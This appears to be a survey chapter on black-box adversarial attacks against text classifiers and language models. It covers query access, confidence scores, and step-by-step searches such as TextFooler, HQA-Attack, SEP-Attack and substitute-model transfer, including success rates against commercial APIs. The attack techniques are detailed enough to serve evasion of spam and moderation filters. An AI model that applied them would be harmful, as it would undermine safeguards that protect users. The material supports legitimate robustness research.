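# The threat model for black-box attacks on language models: query access, fluency, semantic similarity and few model calls

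## The attacker, the target model and the three requirements

In a black-box attack on a language model, an attacker who can send the model text and read its answers, but cannot look inside it, tries to make it err. The attacker looks for an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately altered so that a model that handled the original correctly now gets it wrong. With text, changing a few words can be enough. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained a small neural network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One review complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the network labelled it negative with 78% confidence. Their attack program then changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The network labelled the altered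 review positive with 59.8% confidence, although a human reader would still see it as negative.

"Language model" here means any program that takes in text and returns an answer one can check. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list, such as the topic of a news story or whether one sentence follows from another. Getting a chatbot past its safeguards is a separate problem with different measures of success.

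The closest thing to an official definition is in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's current taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Its glossary defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior of a machine learning model" once the model is in use. Read literally, this covers any modification that the model misjudges, even a complete rewrite. Most of the subject's difficulty comes from two conditions that the document adds elsewhere, that the altered sample is similar to the original and that an altered text must respect the original's semantics.

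A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Here the attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an integrity violation, as distinct from an attempt to block the service or extract private data. The attack happens after training, so the attacker can change the model's input text but not the model itself.

White-box and black-box attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture, parameters and training data. The attacker can therefore calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the model's output, and this makes it far easier to find an input that works. Few outsiders have such access, and Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against the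 worst case. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge and usually relies on query access, the ability to "issue queries to a trained machine learning model and obtain predictions or generations". A query, or model call, is one input sent to the target model and one answer received. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge; for example, they may know the architecture but not the parameters.

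The term "black-box" covers attackers who know equally little about a model but differ in what they learn from a query. With score access, each answer includes confidence scores, the probabilities that the target model assigns to the possible labels. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the chosen label. Many papers call these settings soft-label and hard-label; others call them score-based and decision-based. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses "hard black-box" for an attacker who receives no output from the target model at all, and so has much less information than a hard-label attacker.

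*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) concisely describes the version of the threat model in which the attacker sees confidence scores. The attacker is "not aware of the model architecture, parameters, or training data", can "only query the target model with supplied inputs", and gets back "the predictions and corresponding confidence scores". Alzantot and colleagues had described their own attacker in nearly the same words a year earlier. BERT was a leading language model in 2019, and the paper's attack program, TextFooler, became a standard point of comparison for later attacks.

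This statement doesn't limit the number of queries or specify what other tools the attacker has. The TextFooler attacker uses a large vocabulary of word vectors to find synonyms, a part-of-speech tagger and a neural network to compare sentences, all running on the attacker's own machine. The black-box setting allows this because it restricts only access to the target model.

### The attack as one problem

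Let x be the original text, y the correct answer to it, and F the target model, so that F(x) is the answer the model returns. The attack starts from a text that the model gets right, F(x) = y, and looks for an altered text x′ that meets four conditions:

- F(x′) ≠ F(x)
- Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε
- Flu(x′) ≥ τ
- Q(x′) ≤ B

The first condition is that the altered text causes the model to make an error. In the second, Sim scores how close the original and altered texts are in meaning, and ε is the lowest score allowed. Flu scores how grammatical and natural the altered text is, and τ is the lowest score allowed. Flu takes only x′ because a reader can judge fluency without seeing the original. Q(x′) is the number of queries the attacker used to find x′, and B is the query budget, the most queries the attacker may use on one text.

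These conditions amount to three requirements: an induced error, fluent output that keeps the meaning, and few model calls. Meeting one can make another harder to meet. Alzantot and colleagues let their program change at most 20% of the words in a film review and 25% in a task with shorter texts, and noted that a higher limit would bring more successes but worse texts. Each extra call gives the attacker another chance to succeed, but calls can cost money, and the model's owner can easily notice many near-identical inputs.

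The problem as written is a composite. Jin and colleagues include only the first two conditions in their formal statement. They treat grammar as part of the similarity function and count queries afterwards as a measure of efficiency. The closest published formulation is *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which states the changed label, similarity, fluency and a query budget together, for an attacker with label-only access. However, it sets no minimum for similarity or fluency, and its attacker maximises a quality score that rises with both.

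This changes when an attack stops. TextFooler stops at the first word position where some replacement causes the error, and takes the most similar of the replacements that work there. The attack of Guo and colleagues swaps in random synonyms until the label flips, then uses the rest of its budget to look for a better text that still fools the model. Because the quality score is a weighted sum, a gain in fluency can offset a loss of meaning, which two separate thresholds would prevent.

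The condition F(x) = y ensures that the attack starts from a correct answer. In their formula, Jin and colleagues require only that the model's answer change. If the model had misjudged the original text, the "attack" might well correct the mistake. Guo and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the model's first answer matches the true label.

A second gap, which is harder to close, is that the formula assumes y is still the correct answer to x′ but has no term to check this. The assumption depends on the similarity threshold, which is one source of the disputes over what counts as an error.

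### Why meaning and fluency need separate tests

Fluency and semantic similarity are separate requirements, because a change to a text can meet one and fail the other. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" leaves the line just as fluent but removes the compliment, so a test of fluency alone would accept it. Misspelling the word as "sumer's" introduces an error that a spelling checker would catch, but a human judge testing only for meaning would accept the line because it is still clear what the poet meant.

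Attack programs check meaning and fluency separately. For each word to be replaced, the program of Alzantot and colleagues first checks meaning by collecting up to eight close neighbours from a space of word vectors, adjusted so that near neighbours are synonyms. A separate language model then ranks these candidates by how well they fit the surrounding words, and the program keeps the best four. It queries the target model only after this, to find which of the four moves the prediction most towards the wrong label. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that rebuilds published attacks from common parts, also treats the limit on word-vector distance and the language-model filter as separate constraints on this attack, alongside the cap on changed words.

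Jin and colleagues add another requirement, for a total of three. People should still give the altered text the same label, they should judge that it has the same meaning as the source, and it should look natural and grammatical. They criticize earlier attacks that relied on misspellings for failing to look natural and grammatical.

Keeping the correct label is a different requirement from keeping the meaning, because an edit can change what a text means without changing its label. Suppose a film review mentions that the writer saw the film on a summer's day. Changing "summer" to "winter" changes what the review says but not its verdict on the film. A sentiment classifier that changes its prediction after this edit has clearly made a mistake, even though the edited text no longer means the same as the original. Requiring the same meaning is therefore stricter than requiring the same label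 in this case, and how strict the meaning requirement should be depends on what the attacker needs the text to do.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a different list of requirements. It studies programs that detect machine-generated text, where the attacker wants such text to pass as human writing. The attack should have a low perturbation rate (few changes, with the meaning retained), high readability and few queries. The list leaves out unchanged human judgement, perhaps because a reader's opinion of a passage does not settle whether a machine wrote it. Jin and colleagues report a low number of queries as a result, but here it is a requirement.

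Li and colleagues place few changes and the same meaning under one heading, but an attack can meet either requirement without the other. Inserting "not" into a long review changes one word and can reverse the verdict, while a thorough paraphrase may replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Comparisons between attacks therefore need care, because two papers may both claim high-quality adversarial examples when one has counted edited words and the other has asked people what the text means.

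### Where the problem came from

The attacker who learns through queries comes from research on spam. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that spammers know the filter perfectly. Their spammer can submit messages and learn only whether the filter blocks each one, which is now called label-only access. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and an ideal sales pitch. Every departure from that pitch has a cost because a garbled advertisement sells less. The spammer aims to find the lowest-cost message that gets through, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

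The attacker starts from the blocked message and changes one feature at a time, such as the presence of a word, to match the message that passed. At some point the filter's decision must change, and the last feature changed is one the filter gives weight to. With n features, this takes at most n queries.

Lowd and Meek built on such steps to prove results for linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature and block a message when the total exceeds a threshold. If the features are continuous, the spammer can come as close as desired to the minimum cost. If they are yes-or-no features and every change costs the same, the spammer can keep the cost within twice the minimum, even though working out which features matter can be computationally intractable. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to a wider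 family of classifiers and showed that an attacker can achieve near-optimal evasion without reconstructing the classifier's decision boundary.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, applied the idea to deep neural networks that companies host online. They began with a small set of inputs, queried the target model for labels, and trained a substitute model on them. They then generated new inputs in the directions where the substitute's output varied most, queried the target for labels again, and repeated the process. Because they had full access to the substitute, they could use white-box methods to create adversarial examples against it and then send those to the target. A model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these examples, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. Papernot and colleagues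 state that their attacker saw only labels, although Vassilev and colleagues describe the queries in this line of work as score-based.

Their main examples were images, for which they could define a good adversarial example as the smallest change that produces the error. This definition does not work for text because, as Alzantot and colleagues pointed out, people may not notice a slight change to many pixels, but a reader can see every changed word. Good adversarial text therefore had to be defined by meaning and fluency instead of pixel distance. Alzantot and colleagues believed that nobody had yet explored the black-box setting with scores in language. Without the detail about scores, that claim is too broad, because *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already described attacks on black-box systems for textual entailment and translation, with inputs that were "legible,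 grammatical, and meaningfully similar" to the originals.

### How researchers count successes

Alzantot and colleagues reported attack success rates of 97% on film reviews and 70% on textual entailment, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The attack success rate is the share of attacked, originally correct inputs on which the attack produces an error. The researchers drew 1,000 reviews and 500 sentence pairs from those the target models had classified correctly, so that the models' ordinary mistakes would not inflate the rates. An attempt counted as a failure if it ran out of iterations or needed too many changed words.

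Jin and colleagues instead report accuracy after attack, the share of all test inputs that the target model still classifies correctly once the attack has run. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%. Assuming the attack skips reviews that BERT already misclassified, its success rate on the rest was (90.9 − 13.6) / 90.9, or about 85%. This calculation needs the original accuracy, so a low accuracy after attack means little without it. Neither accuracy after attack nor success rate accounts for the number of queries, which here was 1,134 per review, with reviews averaging 215 words.

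## What queries and confidence scores reveal

An attacker can learn much more from some kinds of feedback from a target model than from others. The table lists five kinds, using an invented news story and an invented classifier that sorts stories into four topics.

| Feedback | What comes back | What the attacker can work out |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | Business 0.53, Technology 0.38, World 0.07, Sport 0.02 | How an edit moves the score of every label, and which wrong label is closest |
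| Top score | Business 0.53 | How an edit moves the score of the chosen label, until the label changes |
| Label alone | Business | Whether an edit changes the answer |
| Free text | "This looks like a business story." | The label, if the wording is clear, and the replies to any further questions |
| Nothing | No answer | Nothing about the target model |

The full list of scores and the top score alone both count as score access. They are equivalent for a classifier with two labels, because the scores add up to 1, but not for one with four. An attacker who sees only "Business 0.53" knows that the other topics share the remaining 0.47, but not that Technology has most of it. The full list also shows the margin, the gap between the scores of the correct label and its strongest rival, which is 0.15 here. Moving 0.08 from Business to Technology would change the answer, while moving it to Sport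 would not, so an attacker who sees the full list will choose edits that push the story towards Technology.

A label without confidence scores gives the attacker less information. When only two labels are possible, each answer carries at most one bit, and after most edits the model returns the same label as before.

Free-text replies are hard to rank against labels and confidence scores. A reply may be vague or name a topic that is not on the list, in which case it gives the attacker less information than a clean label. But the attacker can also ask a model that answers in sentences how confident it is, which might partly replace a score. If the model returns no answer, the attacker cannot tell whether the attack worked.

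### Searching with scores

Access to confidence scores lets an attacker measure progress before the target model makes an error. TextFooler, a program by Jin and colleagues, uses these scores to rank words by how much they affect the model's prediction, then replaces them starting with the most influential.

To rank the words, it sends the original text and then one further copy for each word, with that word deleted. The importance of a word w is the drop in the score of the correct label:

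I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

F_y(x) is the target model's confidence score for the correct label y. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the program also adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves that word up the ranking.

Suppose a classifier labels the review "A slow start, but a wonderful cast and a moving ending" as positive, with a score of 0.90. The review and all the scores in this example are invented.

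| Deleted word | Score for "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| moving | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| but | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| ending | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| cast | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| start | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| and; each "a" | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| slow | 0.95 | −0.05 |

"Slow" has negative importance because deleting a criticism makes the review more positive. TextFooler removes very common words such as "but" and "a" from the ranking, since replacing them would damage the grammar. It therefore starts with "wonderful".

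For each word, the program collects up to 50 synonyms whose word vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original's, and filters them by part of speech and sentence meaning. It then queries the target model with each remaining synonym substituted into the text. Suppose three replacements for "wonderful" remain, and the model's positive score is 0.88 with "marvellous", 0.84 with "splendid" and 0.66 with "terrific". None of them changes the label to negative, so the program keeps "terrific", which lowers the score most, and then tries replacing "moving".

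With "terrific" in place, the classifier's score for "positive" is 0.61 with "touching", 0.46 with "poignant" and 0.42 with "stirring". Both "poignant" and "stirring" make the classifier label the sentence negative, so the search ends with whichever is closer in meaning to the original, say "poignant". Any reader would still take the result as praise: "A slow start, but a terrific cast and a poignant ending."

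This is a greedy search, meaning it takes the best available step at each word and never goes back. It can therefore miss a pair of replacements that would work together but don't look useful alone. The ranking can also mislead, because deleting a word can have a different effect from replacing it, and because the program calculates the ranking only once, on the original text. Once "terrific" replaces "wonderful", "moving" may matter more than its first score suggested.

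TextFooler is much more effective when it ranks words to decide which ones to change. Jin and colleagues also ran it against BERT with the words chosen at random, keeping the replacement step and the share of changed words the same. On short film reviews, the full program cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, while the random version cut it only to 68.3%. On news stories, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5% with the ranking and to 80.8% without it. Both versions used scores to choose the replacements, so the experiment measures only the benefit of knowing which words to change, not the full benefit of having scores.

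### What a label alone allows

With label-only access, the eleven deletions in the example would be almost useless, because none takes the score below 0.5 and the model would answer "positive" every time. The attacker would learn that no single deletion changes the label, but not that "wonderful" matters more than "cast". The attacker would also struggle to choose a replacement, because "terrific" and "marvellous" both return "positive", although "terrific" brings the review much closer to being misclassified.

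One way round this is to query smaller pieces of the text. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) sends each sentence of a review to the classifier separately. A positive review often contains some sentences that the classifier labels negative on their own. The program joins these into one negative text and adds the positive sentences back, first singly and then in combinations. A sentence that turns the joined text positive by itself ranks as most important. The program then tries synonyms in that sentence, or in the joined text, where the label changes more easily than in the full review. If the label changes there, the program counts the synonym as progress, even though the full review's label has not changed.

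The method assumes that the sentences' effects add up, which may not hold when one sentence comments on another. The number of combinations can also grow exponentially with the number of sentences, and the program cannot divide a one-sentence review. Saxena nevertheless reports a success rate above 50% against every model, measured as the drop in accuracy.

Later label-only attacks, including that of Guo and colleagues, mostly cause the error first and improve the text afterwards. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the target model misclassifies the text. The invented review might become "A sluggish beginning, but a terrific troupe and a stirring finale", which we can suppose the classifier labels negative.

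The program then tries restoring each original word and queries the target model to see which restorations preserve the error. Of those, it keeps the one that brings the text closest in meaning to the original. It repeats this with the remaining words until any further restoration would correct the error. In the example, it might restore "cast", "ending", "start" and "slow", while restoring either "wonderful" or "moving" would make the label positive again. The result is "A slow start, but a terrific cast and a stirring ending."

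The attack works without confidence scores because the program measures progress by the text's similarity to the original, which it can calculate on the attacker's own machine. It needs only a label from the target model to check whether the text still causes an error.

A final stage looks for better synonyms for the words that are still changed. For each word, the program tries five random synonyms and keeps the most similar one that preserves the error. It then samples five neighbours of that synonym to estimate which direction in the space of word vectors increases the similarity, and picks the synonym closest to that direction that still preserves the error. In the example, it might replace "stirring" with "poignant", producing the same text as the score-based search.

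Liu and colleagues measured what each stage of HQA-Attack contributed against a small convolutional network. On IMDB film reviews, the random start changed 31% of the words and left a similarity score of 35%. The full attack changed 3.3% of the words and reached a similarity score of 93.1%. Restoring original words accounted for most of the improvement, since a version without the directed search for synonyms changed 3.9% of the words and scored 92.2%.

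The random start alone fooled the models almost every time, cutting BERT's accuracy to 0.1% on IMDB and 1.0% on short film reviews. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore cause errors easily and spends most of the effort making the text resemble the original again. The method also worked on commercial language services from Google and Alibaba, where 350 queries per text produced similarity scores of 81.8% and 83.4%.

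Access to confidence scores should help an attack, but whether it does depends on how efficiently the attack uses them. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same team as HQA-Attack, compared attacks that use scores with attacks that see only the predicted label, with a limit of 100 queries per text. Against BERT on IMDB reviews, TextFooler, which uses scores, had a success rate of 7.1%, while HQA-Attack, which sees only labels, reached 27.8%. BBA, which fits a model to the scores it has already received, reached 45.4%.

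The order was the same on the three other datasets, although on short film reviews BBA beat HQA-Attack by only 61.7% to 61.4%. TextFooler did badly on IMDB partly because the reviews are so long that it usually runs out of queries before it has deleted each word once. The attacks differ in more than their use of scores, so the comparison can't measure exactly how much score access helps.

### Preparing the attack on a substitute model

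An attacker who gets no outputs from the target model can develop the attack on another model. The early substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues still queried the target for labels to train the substitute on, but later attacks do not need those queries.

*Q-FAKER* trains its substitute on a different dataset for the same task. If the target is a spam filter that learned from one collection of emails, the substitute learns from another. The substitute is GPT-2, an older text-generating model, with a small classification layer on top. The attacker trains only this layer, which has about 1,000 parameters.

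The program keeps the first half of the original text and has GPT-2 write a new second half. At each step, it uses the substitute's gradients to adjust GPT-2's internal state to increase the substitute's error, then blends the result with GPT-2's normal predictions to keep the text fluent. It sends only one finished text to the target.

*Q-FAKER*'s success rate varied widely by task. Against a BERT target, it was 5.1% and 0.7% on two spam datasets, but 54.6% and 43.3% on two datasets of sensitive information. Six other attacks, each allowed ten queries, never exceeded 10.0% on these four datasets. Ten queries is a very low limit for an attack like TextFooler, which needs one query per word before it tries a replacement. *Q-FAKER* also requires the attacker to know which task the target performs, and rewriting half the text could easily change its meaning.

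SEP-Attack replaces individual words and uses four substitutes. To attack BERT, for example, it uses ALBERT and RoBERTa, which are close relatives of BERT, and two older kinds of neural network. It calculates the margin between the correct label and its strongest rival for each substitute, and adds the four margins together:

δ(x) = Σₙ wₙ · [Mₙ(x, y) − max over y′ ≠ y of Mₙ(x, y′)]

Mₙ(x, y) is the score that substitute n assigns to the correct label y, and wₙ is its weight. A lower δ means the substitutes as a group are closer to an error. Like TextFooler, the program ranks words by the effect of deleting them, but it does so on the substitutes, where the attacker can run as many trials as the hardware allows.

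Liu and colleagues consider this word ranking unreliable because deleting a word changes the context of the others. SEP-Attack therefore changes more of the text than its limit allows, then restores the original words that raise δ least. It repeats this with several sets of weights to produce many candidate texts, and sends the best ten to the target. The attack succeeds if any of the ten causes an error. Preparing the candidates requires no queries, but the whole attack may use up to ten, and the attacker needs some feedback to know which text worked.

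Against BERT, SEP-Attack succeeded on 58.8% of news stories and 99.1% of IMDB reviews. It also succeeded on 75.3% of reviews sent to Google's commercial service and 64.1% of those sent to Alibaba's, compared with 37.1% and 55.4% for HQA-Attack with 100 queries. Leaving out the step that selects the most promising candidates lowered SEP-Attack's success rate on news stories only from 58.8% to 58.4%, so that step seems to matter little.

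Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*, also use no labelled training data. They sort the texts they want to alter into two clusters by similarity, treat the clusters as labels and train a substitute model to tell them apart. They then divide each cluster again and train further substitutes on the parts. They reason that an edit large enough to move a text between two broad groups will probably also cross one of the target model's finer boundaries.

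Their program runs five existing attack methods against these substitutes. It discards candidates that differ too much from the original or barely change the substitute's score, then keeps the best of those that remain. On sentences with five grades of sentiment, the resulting texts succeeded 35.4% of the time against GPT-4o, 36.9% against GPT-4o mini and 46.0% against Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba. The attacker did not query any of these models while preparing the texts.

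### Why errors transfer only in part

Attacks that use a substitute model depend on transfer, meaning that a text altered to fool the substitute also fools the target. Some transfer is likely because models trained for the same task learn many of the same links between words and labels. If "terrific" is weaker evidence of praise than "wonderful" for one classifier, it may be for another too.

But the classifiers will not have exactly the same boundary between positive and negative. A search that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the text only just past one model's boundary. The review with "poignant" scored 0.46, and a second classifier could easily score it 0.55 and label it correctly.

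Jin and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between models by taking texts that had fooled one model and giving them to others. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled a convolutional network, almost the same as its accuracy on unaltered reviews. The convolutional network correctly classified 84.1% of the reviews that had fooled BERT, against its usual 89.2%. Attacks transferred better in textual entailment, where InferSent correctly classified only 49.4% of the examples that had fooled ESIM, another entailment model, against its usual 84.3%. Jin and colleagues describe the transfer as moderate, which fits the entailment results, but the film reviews transferred very little.

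To improve transfer, SEP-Attack looks for texts well past the boundary. It swaps a few of the changed words for close synonyms and checks whether δ stays low. If a slight change undoes the error on the substitutes, the text probably depends on a peculiarity of those models and is less likely to fool others. SEP-Attack uses several substitutes for a similar reason, since an edit that fools four different models is less likely to exploit a quirk of a single model.

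Using several substitute models is not enough by itself. An earlier attack that simply ran TextFooler on a group of models succeeded against BERT on 19.1% of short film reviews, while SEP-Attack succeeded on 70.2%.

Fewer attacks can be expected to transfer when the target differs more from the substitute models. On news stories, SEP-Attack's success rate fell from 58.8% against BERT to 32.3% against GPT-3.5, a much larger model that the attacker instructs to classify text.

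Wang and colleagues varied the target model's training data. Their altered sentences from a sentiment dataset had a success rate of 45.0% against a model trained on that dataset, but only 19.4% against a model trained to sort questions by type. The rate rose to 85.7% against a model trained to distinguish 28 emotions, probably because so many labels are close together. Success here must mean that the model's answer changed, whether or not its first answer was right, because a model that sorts questions has no correct label for a statement of opinion.

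### Which interfaces return scores

For a large language model, the equivalent of a class score is a token probability. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the attacker asks for a one-word answer, the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the first token can serve as confidence scores. Interfaces generally give these as logarithms, or log-probabilities. An interface that lists only the most likely tokens gives the attacker less information, because the score of an unlikely label is missing until an edit to the input raises it enough to be listed.

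Researchers disagree about how often attackers can see confidence scores. In *HQA-Attack*, Liu and colleagues justify their label-only setting by saying that "most real APIs" (interfaces through which other programs use a service) do not show users these scores, but they give no survey of APIs. Saxena, who also designed a label-only attack, *TextDecepter*, wrote in 2020 that the language APIs of Google, Amazon and Microsoft did return class scores. *TextDecepter* studies labels because a social media platform may run a classifier without showing its scores, so that someone who posts a comment sees only whether it stays up.

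Access depends on the attacker's position as well as on the provider. A developer who pays for an API may receive confidence scores that users of the developer's product never see. *Q-FAKER* argues that a model inside a larger system often gives outsiders no direct answer.

Access to confidence scores differs among the large commercial providers. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) could use log-probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but report that Anthropic's API returned none for its Claude models. More recently, *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) describes a service called the Decisions API, which returns a probability for each label when the model gpt-6-luna answers a multiple-choice question. These cases show that some commercial providers return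 scores, but they are too few to show how common this is, and a provider can change its interface at any time.

### Asking a model how confident it is

If a provider hides a conversational model's confidence scores, an attacker may be able to ask the model how confident it is. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) presents this as a new attack vector for large language models. The stated confidence can replace a real score only if it changes when a small edit to the input brings the model closer to an error.

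Zhang and colleagues tested this with images instead of text. They made repeated small changes to photographs, with a strict limit on how far any pixel could change, until a model that accepts images no longer recognised the object in them. To check the method, they used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model whose real scores they could see. When they asked it to rate its confidence that a photograph contained a dog, it nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95. Such coarse answers hide the small improvements that a step-by-step search relies on, so they are hardly more useful than a label.

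Comparisons worked better. Zhang and colleagues showed the model two versions of a photograph and asked which was less likely to contain the object. On average, its choices agreed with its real scores. It sometimes chose a new version that was worse for the attack, but only when the two were nearly equal. More often it passed over a better version, which slowed the search without misdirecting it. The attacker can therefore keep each change the model chooses, much as TextFooler keeps the replacement that lowers the score most.

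With up to 1,000 queries for each of 57 photographs, this search succeeded on 50.8% of them against GPT-4o mini, 26.3% against Claude Opus 4 and 5.3% against the smallest Qwen model, which always chose the first photograph regardless of their order. The search did better when it started from photographs already prepared on substitute models. Against Claude Opus 4, the prepared photographs succeeded 31.6% of the time alone and 64.9% after the search improved them, so a substitute and the target's own answers can supply different information.

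Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they make better comparisons. The Qwen models fit this pattern, with attack success rates of 5.3%, 21.0% and 47.4% from smallest to largest. In the same experiment, however, GPT-5 mini was harder to fool than the older GPT-4o mini, and Claude Opus 4 was harder to fool than Claude Haiku 3.5 (45.6%). The experiment used only 57 photographs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

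It is uncertain how well comparisons would guide word replacement. An attacker can change an image in many tiny steps, but a word has at most a few dozen synonyms, and each substitution is a visible change. Larger changes might make comparison easier, since the model's harmful mistakes came when two versions were nearly equal, but the search would have fewer options at each step.

An attacker can also ask for the label many times and count the answers. Zhang and colleagues mention agreement between repeated answers as a known sign of confidence. If a model's replies vary between calls and 90 out of 100 are "positive", the attacker has a rough score of 0.90.

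Detecting small differences this way takes many queries. In the invented review, deleting "wonderful" lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.58, and about 25 repetitions of each version would usually reveal the drop. Deleting "ending" lowered the score only to 0.87, and it would take about 900 repetitions of each version for that difference to reach two standard errors.

Asking for a comparison also requires a model that can answer the attacker's questions. A spam filter or comment classifier only returns a decision about a text, so the attacker can't ask which of two drafts came closer to fooling it. If the system always gives the same text the same label, repeating a query reveals nothing new either. In that case, hiding the scores removes the graded signal from the target's answers, and the attacker has to start with a text that already causes an error and work back toward the original, or prepare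 an adversarial text on a substitute model.

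## Semantic similarity: whether the changed text keeps its meaning

TextFooler, HQA-Attack and similar programs rely on automatic scores to keep an altered text close in meaning to the original, so an inaccurate score can let through a text whose meaning has changed. Several studies have compared these scores with the judgements of human readers, who were mostly stricter.

### What it means to keep the meaning

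Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, use a strict definition. Their target models answer questions from a passage supplied with the question, and the attacker may reword the question but not the passage. The reworded question q′ counts as equivalent to the original q only if each entails the other:

Eq(q, q′) = Entail(q ⇒ q′) ∧ Entail(q′ ⇒ q)

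One statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. The test for entailment has to run in both directions because a text can lose content without contradicting the original. "The film has a wonderful cast" entails "The film has a cast", but the second does not entail the first because it leaves out the praise.

Many ordinary synonym swaps would fail this test if a judge applied it literally, since few pairs of words mean exactly the same thing. Studies of word substitution usually rely on a looser standard, whether readers think the meaning has survived. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) show people both texts and ask them to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agree that the changes preserve the original meaning. They propose a minimum average of 4 ("agree").

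A changed text can have a small edit distance from the original, meaning that few characters or words differ, and still not keep its meaning. In one example from Morris and colleagues, BERT labelled a description of a film as "always watchable yet hardly memorable" negative with 83.9% confidence. After TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", BERT labelled it positive with 99.8% confidence. This one-word edit turns a complaint into something like mild praise. The two words are close in other contexts ("I had hardly sat down", "I had just sat down"), which may be why the program treated them as interchangeable.

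Semantic similarity is also confused with an unchanged correct label. An edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label, as in the example of the film seen on a summer's day. The reverse can also happen. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with its synonym "wherefore" preserves the meaning, but "wherefore" was far more common centuries ago, so the correct label may change. If it does, a matching change in the classifier's output is not an error.

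In sentiment and topic classification, the correct label depends on what the text says, so a change that preserves the meaning normally preserves the label too. Attackers can therefore use semantic similarity as a proxy for whether the correct label has stayed the same. This proxy is unreliable when the task is to judge a text's date, dialect or author from how it is written.

### Distance between word vectors

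The simplest automatic measure compares the old word with the new one. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, learned from the words that appear near it. Since "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, ordinary embeddings can place them close together. TextFooler and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which Morris and colleagues call GeneticAttack, use "counter-fitted" embeddings. Counter-fitting moves synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart.

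Some papers measure closeness by the cosine of the angle θ between two vectors and others by the straight-line distance between them. For vectors u and v of length 1, the two are interchangeable:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² − 2(u · v) + ‖v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

A minimum cosine of 0.9 is equivalent to a maximum distance of about 0.45. Morris and colleagues report that TextFooler accepted swaps with a cosine as low as 0.5 and GeneticAttack as low as 0.75, but the TextFooler paper, by Jin and colleagues, gives its minimum as 0.7.

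These embeddings give each word a single vector, even if the word has several senses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, illustrate the problem with a review that says "I highly recommend it". WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms by sense, lists "commend" as a synonym for this sense of "recommend". It also lists "urge" and "advocate", but for a different sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, so they don't suit the review.

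The PWWS attack replaces words with synonyms from WordNet but ignores the sense in which each word is used. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news stories that it had altered to fool BERT. Of the 26,600 replacements, only 20.2% were synonyms for the right sense of the original word, while 75.4% were synonyms for another sense. Most of the rest were different forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

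They then counted the synonyms among the candidates that other attacks use. The 30 nearest neighbours of a word in the counter-fitted embedding included, on average, 0.22 synonyms of the right sense and 1.01 of another sense. When BERT filled in a blank in place of the word, the averages were 0.08 of the right sense and 0.36 of another. These attacks rely almost entirely on later filters to remove bad candidates.

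Chiang and Lee tested one such filter, the cosine between word vectors, by measuring how well it separates synonyms that match the original word's sense from other kinds of replacement. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

| Replacement the filter should reject | Separation from right-sense synonyms |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.980 |
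| Random rare word | 0.919 |
| Random common word | 0.900 |
| Synonym of another sense | 0.627 |
| Another form of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter is good at removing antonyms and unrelated words, but not much better than guessing at removing synonyms of the wrong sense. It does worse than guessing on other forms of the same word because, for example, "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than "commend" is. Raising the threshold therefore removes genuine synonyms before it removes changes of tense or number, even though those changes usually make the sentence ungrammatical.

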